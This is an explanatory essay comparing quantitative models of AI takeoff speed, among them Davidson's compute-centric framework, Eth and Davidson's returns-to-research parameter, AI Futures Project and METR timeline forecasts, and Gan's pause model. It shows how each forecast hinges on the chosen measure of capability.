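Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks it could readily automate, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI could "readily automate" a task if organisations could profitably adapt to it within a year and had enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson's takeoff runs from 20 per cent of tasks to 100 per cent, so it ends about where Bostrom's begins.

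Open Philanthropy's *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version, says that Davidson knows of no straightforwardly measurable quantity for what all AI systems can do together, so the model infers the share of tasks AI can do from effective compute. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 software, training AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks would take 10³² FLOP and training AI that can do all of them would take 10³⁶. The gap is four orders of magnitude, and dividing it by the number of orders of magnitude effective compute grows each year gives the length of the takeoff.

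| Version of the estimate | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Length of takeoff | Average speed (orders per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calculation without AI's help | 4 | 8 years | 0.5 |
| Full model without AI's help | 4 | 12 years | 0.3 |
| Full model with AI's help | 4 | 5 years | 0.8 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3.3 | 3 years | 1.1 |

The best-guess gap of 4 orders of magnitude and the median of 3 years come from different versions, so they shouldn't be combined into a rate of 1.3 orders of magnitude a year. The simulations have a smaller gap because Davidson discarded those that implied AI could already automate a noticeable share of the economy.

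AI's help makes such a difference because people can move to the tasks AI can't do. If AI automates a share x of research tasks, research goes at least 1/(1 − x) times as fast. Davidson's best guess is that with unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, research would go at most 1/(1 − x)³ times as fast. Automating half the tasks would therefore make research 2 to 8 times as fast.

The size of the gap is much harder to defend. Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. People with brains 10 per cent larger score about 5 IQ points higher, and a "heroic" extrapolation from this suggests a gap of about two orders of magnitude. The difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggests about five. In the simple calculation, a gap of two would take two or three years to cross instead of eight. So although the model contains no score for intelligence, its forecast still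 depends on somebody's judgement of how much more able one system is than another.

Davidson's personal forecast has a median of three years and an 80 per cent range from about four months to 20 years. Davidson also expects the next step, from AI that can do every cognitive task to AI far more capable than people, to take less than a year. By then AI could increase the research effort on software more than tenfold.

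### How many times does software double?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine that next step in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine that AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed, so only software can improve.

They illustrate the feedback with AI systems that write research papers. At the start, the chips can run one system, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

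Eth and Davidson describe the difference with one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If S is the quality of the software and R is the total research, then in suitable units

S = R^r

Suppose that research proceeds at a speed proportional to S. Then

dR/dt = S = R^r

Each doubling of R takes twice as much work as the one before, but the software is now 2^r times as good, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and growth explodes. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. (Ord's equation uses the letter r for a different exponent, which relates capability to its own growth, although its threshold is also 1.)

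Suppose the first doubling of software takes a month. With r = 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With r = 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first year with r = 0.7, so a takeoff could be dramatic even if it slows down from the start.

To estimate r from history, researchers compare how fast algorithms improved with how fast the research effort grew.

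| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. The median family of algorithms improved by 28 per cent a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent, and 28 divided by 7 is 4. The image-recognition estimate comes from Epoch AI and ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even in the field that Eth and Davidson consider most relevant, the data fit both a fizzle and an explosion. For today's AI they guess an r between 1 and 4, partly because these figures leave out improvements that give AI new abilities. They lower the range to 0.5–2 for a takeoff with a fixed number of chips.

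### The same loop in other units

The threshold of 1 applies only if research speed is proportional to S. In general, speed may be proportional to S^f, where f is a feedback exponent. Then dR/dt = R^(rf), and growth explodes when rf exceeds 1.

Suppose a modeller replaces S with another measure of the same software, T = S^k. Since S = R^r, T = R^(kr), so the measured return to research is kr instead of r. Since S = T^(1/k), a research speed proportional to S is also proportional to T^(1/k), so the feedback exponent is 1/k instead of 1. The product of the return to research and the feedback exponent is r with either measure.

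| Measure of software | Return to research | Feedback exponent | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| S² | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| √S | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |

All three rows describe the same fizzle. But a modeller will forecast an explosion if they take the return of 1.6 from a study that measured S² and then assume that research speed is proportional to S².

The opposite mistake is just as easy with time horizons. On the conversion from benchmark scores, ten times as much computing power makes a model's time horizon about four times as long, so the horizon grows roughly as computing power to the power 0.6. Suppose better software acts like extra computing power, and r is 1.4 when we measure software by its efficiency. Measured by the horizon, the return is only 0.84. That looks too low for an explosion, but if research speed is proportional to efficiency, it rises with the horizon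 to the power 1.67, and the product is still 1.4. (On a scale that isn't a power of S, such as the ECI, the exponents change as AI improves, but at any moment they still offset each other.)

Eth and Davidson partly avoid the problem by counting software as having "doubled" when AI's total cognitive output has risen as much as it would have from doubling efficiency. This makes research speed proportional to S almost by definition, but it also means that r has to be estimated from data on cognitive output. The image-recognition study measured training efficiency instead, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that its result doesn't translate straightforwardly into a condition for an explosion.

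The loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also needs a number for each link. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, describe the link from capability to the pace of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain. They call their estimates "very loose" and a first draft. They list reasons why an acceleration might not last, such as shortages of data or of computing power for experiments. But they find none of the evidence overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

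### When experiments have to wait for chips

In the models discussed so far, the speed of research depends only on software, but even automated researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's estimate of how research labour affects progress, research speed is the square root of their product. When better software multiplies the labour but the number of experiments stays fixed, research speed grows only as √S. The feedback exponent falls from 1 to 0.5 and an explosion now needs an r above 2, so the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 would mean a fizzle.

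However, better software can also let the same chips run more experiments. If every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of experiments, both inputs grow in proportion to S, the exponent returns to 1, and an r of 1.4 is enough for an explosion. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements of the past decade made much less difference in small training runs, so researchers limited to small runs could have underrated them.

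The historical estimates of r may also be too high for a takeoff with a fixed number of chips. They are calculated as if software progress came from the growing number of researchers, but computing power for experiments was growing too. If the extra computing power caused much of that progress, r would be lower in such a takeoff, which is the main reason Eth and Davidson cut their range in half.

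Training time adds another delay, because a better method has no effect until developers train a model with it, and the largest runs take months. Developers could use part of each improvement to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain in efficiency could cut the next run to a third of the length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it. The AI Futures Project added training runs to its takeoff model in August 2026 and found that very fast takeoffs became less likely.

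### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters and divides the path to superintelligence into stages. AI first automates coding, then "research taste", the judgement needed to choose good experiments. The project defines two of its milestones by what a company would do. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Another milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), is AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually every task.

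These definitions avoid a scale of intelligence, but the model still needs numbers between the milestones. *Pseudocode for the model*, a set of working notes for a separate takeoff simulation, gives one way to quantify taste. In that simulation, a research team with a taste of T picks T experiments at random and runs the best of them. A taste of 8 therefore amounts to three bits of optimisation in Yudkowsky's sense. The programmer has to set by hand the schedule that converts effective compute into faster research, and one option for measuring performance is to fit task lengths to "made-up 'historical data'".

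The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work, because nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

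Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. They subtract one because an uplift of 1 means no speed-up. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

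| Assumption changed | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Goal of 32, as in the full model | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Uplift in August 2026 of 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift in August 2026 of 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |

The starting point matters most, and it is the only one of the three that anyone could observe at the time. An Anthropic staff survey gave an uplift of about 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low.

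The forecast also depends heavily on whether we subtract 1 from uplift before extrapolating. According to the surveys, coding uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed, which is uplift minus 1, grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. If that continues, uplift would reach the goal of 20 in another five months. If we instead assume that uplift itself grows exponentially, it doubled about every four months and would reach 20 in another ten.

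Lifland and colleagues also tried using AI companies' revenue, and found that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which they take as a somewhat encouraging sign. This agreement is limited reassurance, because each measure only sets the requirement for an Automated Coder and the rest of the model stays the same. Their own median dates for an Automated Coder differed more than the dates from the three measures, with November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

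In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and give TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. They compared several ways of extending the evidence, and changed their minds after METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. From METR's report, they infer that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of that happening by November.

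| What they extended | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift for each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff, exponentially | Mid-2028 |

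The dates span about a year and a half, and the two latest come from methods that ignore any further speed-up from automation. The full model gives the earliest date because it includes that speed-up and starts with a higher level of research taste. Requiring the simulations to also match a lower estimate for May made the forecast slower.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which is little evidence of what happens afterwards. AI might still need data from other fields before it could outperform experts in them. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration, since the only alternative cause METR ruled out was faster growth in computing power for training. If so, the 1.7 figure overestimates AI's own contribution, and a model calibrated to it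 will forecast too much feedback.

### An index from 0 to 1

The economist Li Gan gives capability no natural unit at all. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, which asks how long two rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development, capability is an index F that is 0 for an Automated Coder and 1 for TED-AI. Its growth follows

dF/dt = θ × 10^F × √(research compute)

where θ is a constant. For the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at F = 1 as at F = 0. Because of the square root, four times the computing power only doubles the pace. Computing power doubles every six months, and the takeoff lasts 18 months, reaching F = 0.5 after about 15.

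The 18 months can't count as a separate forecast, because Gan takes the figure from an AI Futures Project scenario and chooses θ to match it. The tenfold speed-up is also an assumption, and it depends on the index. Suppose we measure the same systems by

G = (1 − 10^(−F)) / 0.9

This index also runs from 0 to 1 between the same two milestones and ranks every system in the same order. But if we rewrite Gan's equation in terms of G, the factor of 10^F cancels out:

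dG/dt = constant × √(research compute)

Capability no longer affects the speed of research, and any acceleration comes from the growing number of chips. The takeoff still lasts 18 months, but it now reaches the halfway point after 11 months. Without a way to measure a system at F = 0.5, nobody could tell whether AI had sped up research tenfold or not at all.

Gan proves some results that hold for many shapes of the feedback, so they don't depend on the factor of ten. The numerical examples depend more on such assumptions. In the model, a country that is behind closes a fixed share of the gap in F each month by learning from the leader's work. If it closed a fixed share of the gap in G instead, it would generally catch up at a different time, and that time determines how long the pause can last.

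### How far do forecasts move?

Modellers have published several tests and revisions that show how much a forecast depends on their choices. A blogger called titotal criticised the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of a takeoff during 2027. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the project accepted that the model contained errors and reported the effect of fixing them. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

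METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports the largest effect in the table, for a parameter that sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier to achieve than the last. The final row comes from ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026), which divides research taste into two skills: judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, and judging whether the thing being measured has any real value. In the AI Futures Project's model, taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. *AI Takeoff* keeps that rate for the first skill but assumes only half a standard deviation for the second, because it is hard to give an AI feedback on that skill.

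| Change | What the model forecasts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors and weak points | Superhuman coder | August 2027 | November 2029 |
| Faster horizon trend, lower threshold, new data | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Whether horizon doublings get easier | Automated Coder | 2028 | 2049 |
| 100,000 times less computing power needed for AGI | Length of Davidson's takeoff | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
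| Slower improvement in one part of research taste | TED-AI | June 2027 | February 2029 |

Lowering the threshold probably explains only part of the change in the second row. Going from three years to one shortens the forecast by about 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. METR describes the third row as a result the model could give, though nobody has actually made that revision. It suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value. METR's own model has eight parameters and doesn't treat coding and research taste as separate skills. For that reason, METR uses it to estimate when research will be automated, and leaves the takeoff that follows to more detailed models.

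In Davidson's tests, the computing power needed for AGI affected the length of takeoff more than any other parameter, followed by the size of the gap. A wider gap lengthens takeoff, but if the computing power needed for AGI stays the same, it also brings AGI forward, because weaker systems start helping with research earlier.

Even checking a forecast against events requires choosing a measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures of progress were moving at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66 per cent, averaging over individual predictions gave 75 per cent, and taking the median gave 84 per cent. By August they put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research and concluded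 that the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.
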